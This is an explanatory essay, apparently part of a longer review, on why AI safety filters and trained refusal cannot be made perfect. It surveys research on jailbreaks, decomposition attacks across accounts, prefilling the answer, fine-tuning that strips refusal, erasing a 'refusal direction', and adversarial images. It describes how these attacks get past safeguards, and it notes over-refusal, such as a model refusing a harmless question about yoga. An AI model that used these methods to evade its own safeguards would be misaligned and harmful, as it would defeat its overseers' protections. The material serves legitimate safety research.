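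A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes can still make them rarely. Take a finite set of outputs that covers more than 99.9% of what users normally receive. A filter that passes only the permitted outputs in this set never passes a forbidden one, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Amer and colleagues use this construction to show that undecidability does not impose a minimum average error on filters. Such a filter always exists, though nobody has a general way to build one when the rule is undecidable. Since real models limit the length of their answers, even a perfect filter exists in principle.

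A filter with a low average error can still fail often against determined attackers, because they search for the inputs it gets wrong. If one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker and half of those requests succeed, the filter lets a harmful answer through only once in 200,000 requests. Amer and colleagues' formula for the minimum expected loss per request does not include the filter's average error. It is ασλ, where α is the share of requests that come from attackers, σ is their success rate and λ is the least damage a success causes.

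### Filters that reword prompts

A safeguard can reword a suspicious prompt and pass the safer version to the model instead of blocking it. Ball and colleagues extend their result to this kind of filter, provided that a hidden statistical pattern in the prompt can survive the rewording. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves, without using cryptography, that no rewording safeguard can be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewordings), preserve utility (safe prompts stay as they are) and be complete (every prompt comes out safe) at the same time.

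The proof gives each prompt a danger score and counts it as safe if the score is below a threshold. For example, if prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1, scored by their position, and the threshold is 0.5, the safeguard leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. These points approach 0.5, so by continuity their rewordings must approach the rewording of 0.5. The safeguard therefore has to leave 0.5 unchanged too, although 0.5 is not below the threshold. The same reasoning works in any connected space (one that is all in one piece), because the safe region there always has an edge that it doesn't include. The proof-checking language Lean has verified the mathematics, so the only doubt is whether the theorem describes real safeguards.

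A prompt exactly on the threshold may also do no harm. Bhatt and colleagues note that a developer can set the threshold where the model still politely refuses. They have a stronger theorem about prompts that stay clearly unsafe, but it requires the danger score to rise steeply at the threshold. The condition is G > ℓ(K + 1), where G is the steepness of the rise, ℓ is how fast the score changes along the path on which the safeguard moves prompts, and K limits how far apart the safeguard can push two neighbouring prompts. If the score changes equally fast in every direction, no safeguard meets this condition and the theorem doesn't apply.

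The experiments give this stronger theorem only slight support. Bhatt and colleagues mapped prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, by how indirect each request was and how much authority the user claimed. The map had 82 filled cells, 66 of them unsafe. In one test the "safeguard" changed nothing, so the theorem was almost certain to predict correctly that all 66 would stay unsafe. In a better test, a simulated safeguard shifted every cell smoothly. The theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. Simulated safeguards that could jump far enough across the map left no unsafe cells.

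Continuity is also a doubtful assumption for text. Typed prompts are separate strings with nothing in between, so there need not be an unbroken path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. In one of the paper's own counterexamples, which has only two separate prompts, a safeguard can have all three properties. Bhatt and colleagues respond that one can fit a continuous surface through any finite set of observed prompts and scores. This is true, but the point where the safeguard fails may then lie between real prompts and not correspond to anything a person can type.

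They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which needs no continuity. If a safeguard leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. When it changes an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt s, it also leaves s unchanged, so both come out as s. This is a mild limit, since merging prompts is how such a safeguard works, but it means that anyone looking for attacks has to inspect the prompts before the safeguard rewords them.

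The trilemma doesn't apply to a filter that only blocks prompts, because such a filter isn't continuous. On the line from 0 to 1, it passes everything below 0.5 and replaces everything else with the same harmless message. Bhatt and colleagues say this, and they also exclude output filters and safety training from their result. But a blocking filter still has to work out which side of the threshold a prompt is on, and a filter with too little computing power can fail at this.

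### Harm assembled from harmless answers

Some attackers avoid sending any harmful request by splitting a harmful task into acceptable questions, asking them in separate conversations and combining the answers themselves. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of attackers who had a model draft cover letters and answer interview questions as parts of a larger misuse. Neither perfect refusal of harmful requests nor a perfect filter that judges one exchange at a time would stop such attackers, so neither is enough to make a system safe.

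The attacker has to know how to combine the pieces, which limits the danger. Glukhov and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that a model that outputs single letters reveals nothing, because anyone who can arrange the letters into a harmful text already knows the text.

In a second paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much a set of answers gives away. They take a dangerous question and compare the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before the conversations (p) and after them (p′). The leakage is

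p′ log(p′/p).

With natural logarithms, a rise in confidence from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% gives only 0.02. Confidence grows ninefold in both cases, but the formula multiplies by p′ because the attacker in the second case still has almost no idea of the answer. The measure includes only confidence in dangerous answers, so learning something harmless doesn't increase it.

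In the experiments, small open-weight models attacked a larger model protected by filters. The questions came from a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. On biology, splitting the questions produced an average leakage of 0.95 with one attacking model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for an automated jailbreak method. Splitting also set off the filters less often. Its advantage was smaller on chemistry, and with one of the two attacking models it could have been due to chance. Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than making a weapon, so these numbers are better for comparing methods than for judging danger.

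To guarantee safety against this kind of attack, a developer would have to limit the total leakage over many answers. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε on average, k answers from separate conversations leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between the answers. That term is zero if the answers are independent given what the attacker already believed. To keep the total fixed, the developer has to make ε inversely proportional to the number of questions an attacker can ask.

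Their example safeguard does this randomly. It returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak. Suppose the worst answer could leak 0.5, and the developer wants a hundred independent answers to leak no more than 0.5 in total. Then ε is 0.005 and t is 1%, so the model answers one question in a hundred. The same rate applies to honest users, who lose 99% of the model's usefulness.

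A less crude safeguard might do better, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much an honest user can learn under any safeguard that keeps leakage below ε. The limit is strict only when the honest user's question is close to the dangerous one, so students of infectious disease would lose far more than people who want help baking a cake.

### Safeguards that remember earlier requests

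A monitor that looks at many requests together can detect when someone is collecting the pieces of a harmful task. It can also act after the task has begun. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which covers AI agents that use tools, gives a monitor credit for an alarm at any time between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. But the monitor needs a way to link related requests, and an attacker may use several accounts that the company can't connect.

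In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate how many harmless requests a company must block to stop such an attack. Suppose eleven people ask for the same ordinary help, ten for harmless purposes and one as part of an attack, and the company can't tell them apart. To block the attacker half the time, it must block five of the other ten on average. More generally, if D harmless requests ask for the least requested piece of the task and the company is willing to block B of them, an attacker with a single try at each piece succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − B/D. This holds even if the monitor has unlimited memory and computing power, and perfect knowledge of what each request could contribute to a harmful task.

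The company does better if honest users keep returning under familiar accounts, since it can then treat new accounts with more suspicion. This advantage disappears when attackers can retry. Attackers learn from each decision which requests get through, while the company never finds out whether a block was correct. None of the ten monitors that Sun and colleagues tested reliably stopped the attacks while keeping false blocks within the experiment's limits.

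### What a change of design can avoid

Developers can avoid many of these limits. They can avoid the trilemma by blocking prompts instead of rewording them. If a filter has too little compute to decode a prompt, they can train the model itself to refuse what it decodes. For AI agents, they can partly avoid undecidability by monitoring actions instead of judging text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action of a running program and can stop each one. The monitor only has to check whether the next action is banned, not predict what the program will do. This doesn't help when the harm comes from what a person learns from an answer, because the monitor then has to judge the text before delivering it.

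When honest and dishonest users want the same answer and nobody can tell them apart, either both get it or neither does. No design can avoid this choice, and even a perfectly trained model or a human expert at a help desk would face it. The company can only make such cases rarer, by finding out more about its users or by controlling what they can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues suggest linking accounts reliably, imposing a real cost for opening new ones, and restricting tools. They acknowledge that these measures make the service harder to access.

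Such costs also matter for attacks on the safeguards themselves. When NIST announced the Gödel-based proof in June 2026, NIST's Vassilev described the practical goal as a state where the "cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". None of the theorems about filters or split tasks shows that this goal is impossible to achieve.

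## What a decade of work on adversarial images suggests

Image recognition researchers have worked for more than a decade on a similar problem, which is how to make a neural network resist inputs designed to make it fail. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing a picture's pixels so slightly that people could hardly see the difference could make a network mislabel it. The method worked on every network studied, and many of the altered pictures, called adversarial examples, also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) later described single patterns that fool a network when added to almost any picture, much as a universal jailbreak works across many requests.

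Random changes to an image reduce a classifier's accuracy far less than changes chosen to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a simple classifier still got 51% right. Changes about a seventeenth as large, but chosen to fool that classifier, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributes this to the way networks add up their inputs. Suppose a network's score for "panda" is a sum of pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, and all the weights are the same size. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. If someone shifts every value by the same small amount in the direction that lowers the score, the total effect is 3,072 times that of a single shift. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically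 only about √3,072, or 55, times that of a single shift. A network can therefore do well on random tests and still fail badly against someone who chooses the input.

### Training against the worst case

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the altered pictures correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min–max problem:

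min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ are the network's parameters and δ is the attacker's change to the picture. S is the set of permitted changes, L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and E is the average over all pictures. For each picture, the attacker picks the permitted change that makes the network most wrong. The developer then looks for the parameters that minimise the average of these worst results. S commonly allows each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by at most 8.

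A program calculates which way to change each pixel to increase the network's error, takes about ten small steps in that direction without exceeding the limit, and trains the network on the resulting image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that such a training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

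If L is close to zero even for the worst permitted change, no permitted change can fool the network. But the program only finds the worst change approximately. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended in different places, but L was almost the same at all of them, so any much worse change would be hard to find by this method. They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach".

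### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Most other defences did much worse. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all of which their designers claimed could withstand an attacker who sees the whole network. Seven of them interfered with the attacker's search, for example by adding randomness or a processing step with abrupt jumps, so that the attacker could no longer calculate how to change the pixels. This made the network's weaknesses harder to find but did not remove them. When Athalye and colleagues adapted their search to each defence, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven, used on their own, and to 55% for the other. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute what Mądry and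 colleagues had claimed for theirs.

Designers responded by attacking their own defences before publishing them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences designers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline network. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The team's attacks were simpler than the designers', but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences.

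Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random. Even so, their result is a reason for caution when a company reports that its own staff tried and failed to jailbreak its model. The designers of these defences were experts who knew they should adapt their attacks to the defence, and they still missed weaknesses that outsiders found with well-known tools.

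### Slow progress on small pictures

Adversarial training has lasted, but it has improved slowly. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of attacks on every network and lowers a network's score if someone finds a better attack. The table gives the best entry published by the end of each year, when attacks may change each colour value by at most 8.

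| Best entry by the end of | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| (no defence) | 94.8% | 0% |
| 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2017 entry is the method of Mądry and colleagues. They measured 46% at the time, so years of stronger attacks have lowered the figure by only about two points. The 2024 entry is from Bartoldson and colleagues, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

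Some researchers report slightly higher figures. One group added a component to the leading network and raised its accuracy under the standard attacks to 75.3%, but an attack adapted to that component reduced it to 73.1%, lower than the original network scored under attack. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues measured 75.0% for a network of a different design that the leaderboard doesn't list. By any of these figures, attackers can still fool the best networks on about a quarter of the pictures, even though the changes must be tiny and the designers knew the rules in advance.

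Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, the counterpart of over-refusal in chatbots. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust networks for CIFAR-10 with ordinary ones. On unaltered pictures, the robust networks scored on average 12 percentage points below the best ordinary network and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

Formal guarantees exist, but they reduce accuracy far more. One network on the leaderboard provably labels 32% of the test images correctly under any permitted change, but it labels only 45% correctly when the images are unaltered.

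To find out whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures. They fitted formulas to the results, the simplest of which has the form

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited training pictures of perfect quality. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than their best network needed. This is a very long extrapolation, and it assumes that nobody finds a better training method.

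They also found that people wouldn't do much better than 90%. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures, out of 10,000, that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would label all the others correctly, the average human score is 90.5%. The team judged that, after alteration, 727 of these pictures no longer clearly showed the object in their label, and some plainly showed something else. Without those 727, the network scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%. The study is small, and the attacker had designed the pictures to fool the network, not people. But it suggests that the gap between 74% and 90% is a real weakness of the networks, and that the last ten points are mostly due to a fault in the benchmark.

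### Theories of why robustness is hard

Several theorems offer explanations, each for a simplified case. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two classes of points that form overlapping bell-shaped clouds. A single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows roughly with √d, where d is how many numbers describe each point. This result holds for every learning method but not for every kind of data. When the points contain only the values +1 and −1, they show that a suitable classifier removes most of the need for extra examples. The leaderboard is consistent with the general idea that robustness takes more data, since its best network trained on 300 million synthetic pictures.

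*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, describes a task in which accuracy and robustness conflict. One strong clue matches the correct label with probability p, say 95%. There are also many weak clues that are almost useless separately but together nearly always give the right answer. An attacker who shifts every weak clue slightly can make them all point the wrong way, but can't reverse the strong one. The paper proves that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of e has an accuracy under attack of at most e × p/(1 − p). If e is 1%, that is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95% with or without an attack, which is four points below the first classifier's ordinary accuracy. The theorem doesn't show that photographs have this structure, and human eyesight suggests that a classifier can do fairly well at both.

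Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, show that a robust classifier can exist but take too much computation to find. They construct a task for which a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust classifier. An ordinary accurate classifier is easy to learn for this task, but no efficient algorithm in a broad class, those that learn only from averages over the data, can find the robust one. As with the model that Ball and colleagues built to defeat filters, the proof establishes that such a case exists but doesn't show that it is typical.

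The most general of these results is *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), by Bubeck and Sellke. It concerns networks that fit their training examples so closely that they also fit the random errors in the labels. If such a network has P parameters and is trained on n examples of d numbers each, the steepest slope of its output must be at least about √(nd/P). Keeping the output smooth therefore takes roughly nd parameters, whereas about n are enough just to fit the examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 150 million. Mądry and colleagues had already found in experiments that robust networks need to be much larger than ordinary ones. The law assumes data of a certain regular kind, and it gives a minimum size for a smooth network but doesn't show that larger networks will be robust.

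The four theorems make it less surprising that image classifiers remain weak. But none of them is about a model that writes text, and they don't establish how often a trained chatbot must fail.

### Why chatbots may be harder to protect

Rando and colleagues argue that language models make every part of the problem harder. The min–max formula needs a set S of permitted changes, but a chatbot's attacker can type anything. Adversarial training also needs a program that can repeatedly find something close to the worst attack. Such programs exist for images and outperform people, but a program that attacks prompts must choose among separate words instead of adjusting pixels smoothly, and it has no formula for measuring harm. Rando and colleagues describe automated search as close to random guessing and say that the best attacks often come from human experts. Developers therefore train their models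 to refuse known jailbreaks, which is a much weaker form of adversarial training.

Failed defences are also harder to notice in chatbots than in image classifiers. Researchers can test an image classifier by counting mislabelled pictures, but chatbot tests usually rely on a language model as judge. If the defence uses a filter similar to that judge, both can miss the same attacks, giving the defence a nearly perfect score. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so outsiders can't easily repeat a test. Athalye and Tramèr and their colleagues needed access to the full defence to make their corrections.

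Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist average attacks better, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case. They argue that if researchers can't solve the small, well-defined problem of adversarial images, there is little hope of solving the larger, vaguer problem of attacks on language models. This is a persuasive argument against expecting perfect refusal, since image networks still fail on a quarter of the pictures even when the attacker is much more tightly limited.

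### Why chatbots may be easier to protect

The image record is a weaker guide to how much effort it must take to attack a chatbot, because the benchmark favours the attacker in ways that a commercial service need not. An image classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas a chatbot can decline to answer, and its developer needs very strong protection only for a few kinds of request, such as help with biological weapons. If one ordinary request in a thousand touches on such a subject and the developer wrongly refuses a fifth of those, users as a whole lose 0.02% of their answers, though biologists lose a much larger share. Rando and colleagues discuss a similar argument, that a model only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the context. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including harmless-looking answers to a harmful question that has been split into parts,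 which Glukhov and colleagues studied.

The benchmark also gives attackers the network's parameters and as many tries as they like, at no risk. Keeping the parameters secret helps somewhat even with images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues got 64% right when attackers had to prepare their pictures on a different network, compared with 46% when they could see its parameters. Unless the model is open-weight, a company can also monitor its users, ban attackers and train the model on the attacks they find. If an attack takes 1,000 tries and the company closes each account after 50 suspicious ones, the attacker needs 20 accounts. The leaderboard records the share of pictures the network still classifies correctly under attack, not the time or money the attacker spends. Rando and colleagues object that secrecy and complexity also keep independent researchers from finding flaws, which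 has led to serious security failures elsewhere.

Finally, an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for dangerous instructions needs those instructions to be correct. If a process has ten steps and the model independently gets each one right 90% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time. The attacker may not know which steps are wrong, and Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would produce a working design. They add that many automated tests count any non-refusal as a success, so published success rates can overstate the danger. But this protection comes from the model's mistakes and shrinks as models improve. It also does little against fraud, since a swindler can judge whether a letter is persuasive by reading it.

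## Experiments on why trained refusal is shallow

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why attackers have found real chatbots so easy to jailbreak, and researchers still use both. Proofs and research on image classifiers give general reasons to doubt that refusal can be perfect, but they don't explain why jailbreaking has been so easy.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" gives two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these objectives conflict. For example, the prompt might set innocent-looking style rules that leave the model no natural way to word a refusal. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety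 training does, so a model may learn to read an unusual encoding without ever seeing a refusal of a request written in it. It can then understand a harmful request in that encoding and answer it as if it were harmless.

Wei and colleagues built attacks from both ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own safety testing. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered one request and Claude answered none. The best single attack on GPT-4, which combined several techniques, worked on 94% of the requests, and the best on Claude worked on 84%. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on each model. The team counted any answer on the topic as a success, whether or not it was accurate.

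The attacks also weakened when the team removed the feature that was supposed to make them work. GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests when given one set of rules that discouraged refusal, but none when the rules were reversed. An encoded version of the requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 but only 3% on the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read it. A more capable model can therefore have weaknesses that a less capable one lacks.

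Wei and colleagues therefore argue that larger models and more data won't solve either problem. Safety training has to cover each new ability a model gains. The usual training objective also penalizes the model for moving away from its pretrained version, which keeps the two close at the expense of safety. Su and colleagues later blamed the same penalty for the survival of harmful answers. Wei's team couldn't look inside either company's models, so its evidence for both explanations is indirect.

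Refusal can be inconsistent even when nobody adapts an attack to the model. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) reworded about 65 requests that GPT-4.1 had refused, and a similar number that GPT-4o had refused, 25 times each. Each model refused about 95% of the rewordings but answered at least one version of roughly three in ten of the original requests. What the request asked for mattered more than how it was worded. No rewording of a request for malware code succeeded, while 16% to 24% of those for ransomware texts did. Some rewordings asked only for a general description, so not every success was as harmful as an answer to the original request would have been.

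Attackers can also combine techniques, and *Jailbroken* found that combinations were the strongest attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes this to mismatched generalisation. A model may withstand each technique separately but fail when a combination produces a prompt outside what its safety training covered.

### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a more specific weakness. A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability that it gives a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

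π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the first token of the harmful answer. If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is 1, meaning the model would always finish the harmful answer once it had begun. In ordinary use, such a model looks the same as one that would stop at any point in the answer.

To find out which kind of model developers were producing, the team compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the same models before that training. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and, at each token, measured how much the two versions' predictions of the next token differed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

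Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)),

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the trained and untrained versions give to the next token w. It is zero when the two versions agree. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer, so safety training had mostly changed how answers begin.

Models without safety training behaved much more safely when their answers began with a few words of refusal. Llama without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers wrote the opening words of a refusal for it, the figure dropped to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, a pattern the model had learned in pretraining. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect just by making the model start with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The safety-trained Llama started 96% of its answers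 to these requests this way.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training produces this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start to explain a crime and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it writes after a harmful opening.

This weakness helps explain several seemingly unrelated kinds of attack. Some services let the user write the start of the model's answer, which bypasses the refusal directly. Automated searches often look for a prompt that makes an agreeable opening likely. Even repeated sampling can succeed, because the model may eventually start its answer differently.

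As a remedy, the team trained Llama 2 further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. Where it gives two figures, each comes from a different set of requests.

| Attack | Before deeper training | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
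| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for a prompt | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Sampling with varied settings | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

The model lost little of its usefulness. Judges preferred its answers to an older model's 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% of the time afterwards. The training worked best against the attack it imitated, and automated search still succeeded on almost a fifth of the requests.

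Later tests gave mixed results. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) applied this kind of training to five models and attacked them with six jailbreak methods. The average attack success rate across methods fell from 10.9% to 2.2% on Llama 3 8B, but only from 47.5% to 39.6% on Gemma 2 9B. Other kinds of training can also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over three models, staged training suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did.

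### What light retraining undoes

A safeguard concentrated in a few tokens is also easy to remove from an open-weight model. When Qi and colleagues retrained the safety-trained Llama 2 on a small set of harmful answers, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six. Training changes a model most where its predictions are furthest from the examples. For a model that nearly always starts with a refusal, the gap is largest in the opening tokens of a harmful answer, so the first few steps mostly change the predictions that the safeguard depends on.

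Retraining can weaken refusal even when nobody intends it to. Llama 2 answered 23.4% of the harmful requests after being retrained to summarise conversations. The same retraining raised Gemma's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so this side effect depends on the model.

The team also tried a training objective that penalises changes to the first five tokens. After retraining on harmful examples, Llama answered 4.6% of the requests with this penalty and 88.9% without it. The penalty could protect a company that retrains models for customers on its own computers, but it doesn't help with an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the parameters can retrain without it. Models trained to recover from harmful openings were also still vulnerable to retraining on harmful examples. These experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024, but the *Deep Ignorance* study reported the same weakness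 in 2025.

### One direction that controls refusal

Refusal also looks fragile when researchers examine a model's internals. As a language model processes text, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers, often several thousand. Researchers treat these numbers as coordinates, so a concept can correspond to a direction, and the model's position along that direction shows how strongly the concept is present. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal direction in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

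"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" looked for a direction in each model's activations that controls refusal. The researchers averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They did this at many points in the model and kept the direction that had the most effect on refusal. When they erased it from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

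Editing the parameters makes the change permanent and hardly affects the model's other abilities. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edit raised the attack success rate from 8.5% to 78.0% for Qwen 72B. After the same edit, the rate for Llama 2 70B was 4.4% with its usual written safety instructions and 62.9% without them. People who run the model themselves can leave those instructions out.

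Attackers who can only send prompts can't make such an edit, but their prompts may have a similar effect. Coalson and Hong measured the same kind of direction under six jailbreak methods and found that all six weakened it, in one case by 83%.

### Several directions, but little backup

Later studies found more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, they found regions of directions that control refusal, including some that work independently of each other. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime and pointing out that a question is incomplete. Each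 kind had its own direction, but adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusal.

Having several directions doesn't protect a model if removing one stops it refusing, as it did in the four models on which Coalson and Hong tested this. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports different results for Qwen 3, a newer family of models that reason before they answer. The table shows the share of plain harmful requests that each model answered after Winninger removed a given number of directions.

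| Qwen 3 model | None removed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| 4 billion | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| 14 billion | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Within this family, refusal in the larger models depends less on any one direction. Size alone can't explain this, because the much larger Qwen 72B lost most of its refusals when Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction in the earlier study. The search may also have missed the directions that matter in the 14-billion-parameter model. Winninger warns that scores from the language models used as judges vary with the instructions they are given, and that the findings may not apply to other model families.

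Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found a similar difference in four open-weight reasoning models. Removing a refusal direction made all four more compliant, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems more entangled with other abilities in these models, which makes it harder to remove without damaging those abilities.

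### A model can register harm and still answer

Recognising that a request is harmful and deciding to refuse it are separate steps inside a model. Building on work by Zhao and colleagues, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the two were nearly at right angles, so one signal can change while the other stays the same.

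Jailbreaks exploited this in different ways. A role-playing attack weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. An attack that rewrote the request weakened the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal, and one that disguised the request as computer code weakened both. Once the model began writing the harmful answer, the harmfulness signal appeared strongly under the first two attacks and more weakly under the third, but by then the model had already committed to answering. The rewriting attack fits poorly with the single-direction account, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active at the end of the prompt.

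Two other studies found signs of harm after refusal had failed. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that these signs become easier to detect as the model gets further into a harmful answer, but are clear only if the tester inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested a small Qwen model after an attacker had bypassed its refusal by supplying the start of the answer. A monitor that read the model's internal harmfulness signal caught every harmful request in the test and raised no false alarms.

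Turning this signal back into refusal was much harder. In the same study, strengthening the harmfulness signal during the attack restored refusal on 71% to 83% of harmful requests at the best settings, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones. Chua and colleagues did better by retraining models to activate the harmfulness and refusal signals together. This cut the average success rate of four jailbreak methods by more than three quarters on both of their main models, without increasing over-refusal.

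### Refusal that fades during reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, which gives it more time to notice that a request is harmful, but also more time for refusal to fade. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal signals and used it to estimate, at every point in the reasoning, how likely the model was to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the estimate rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

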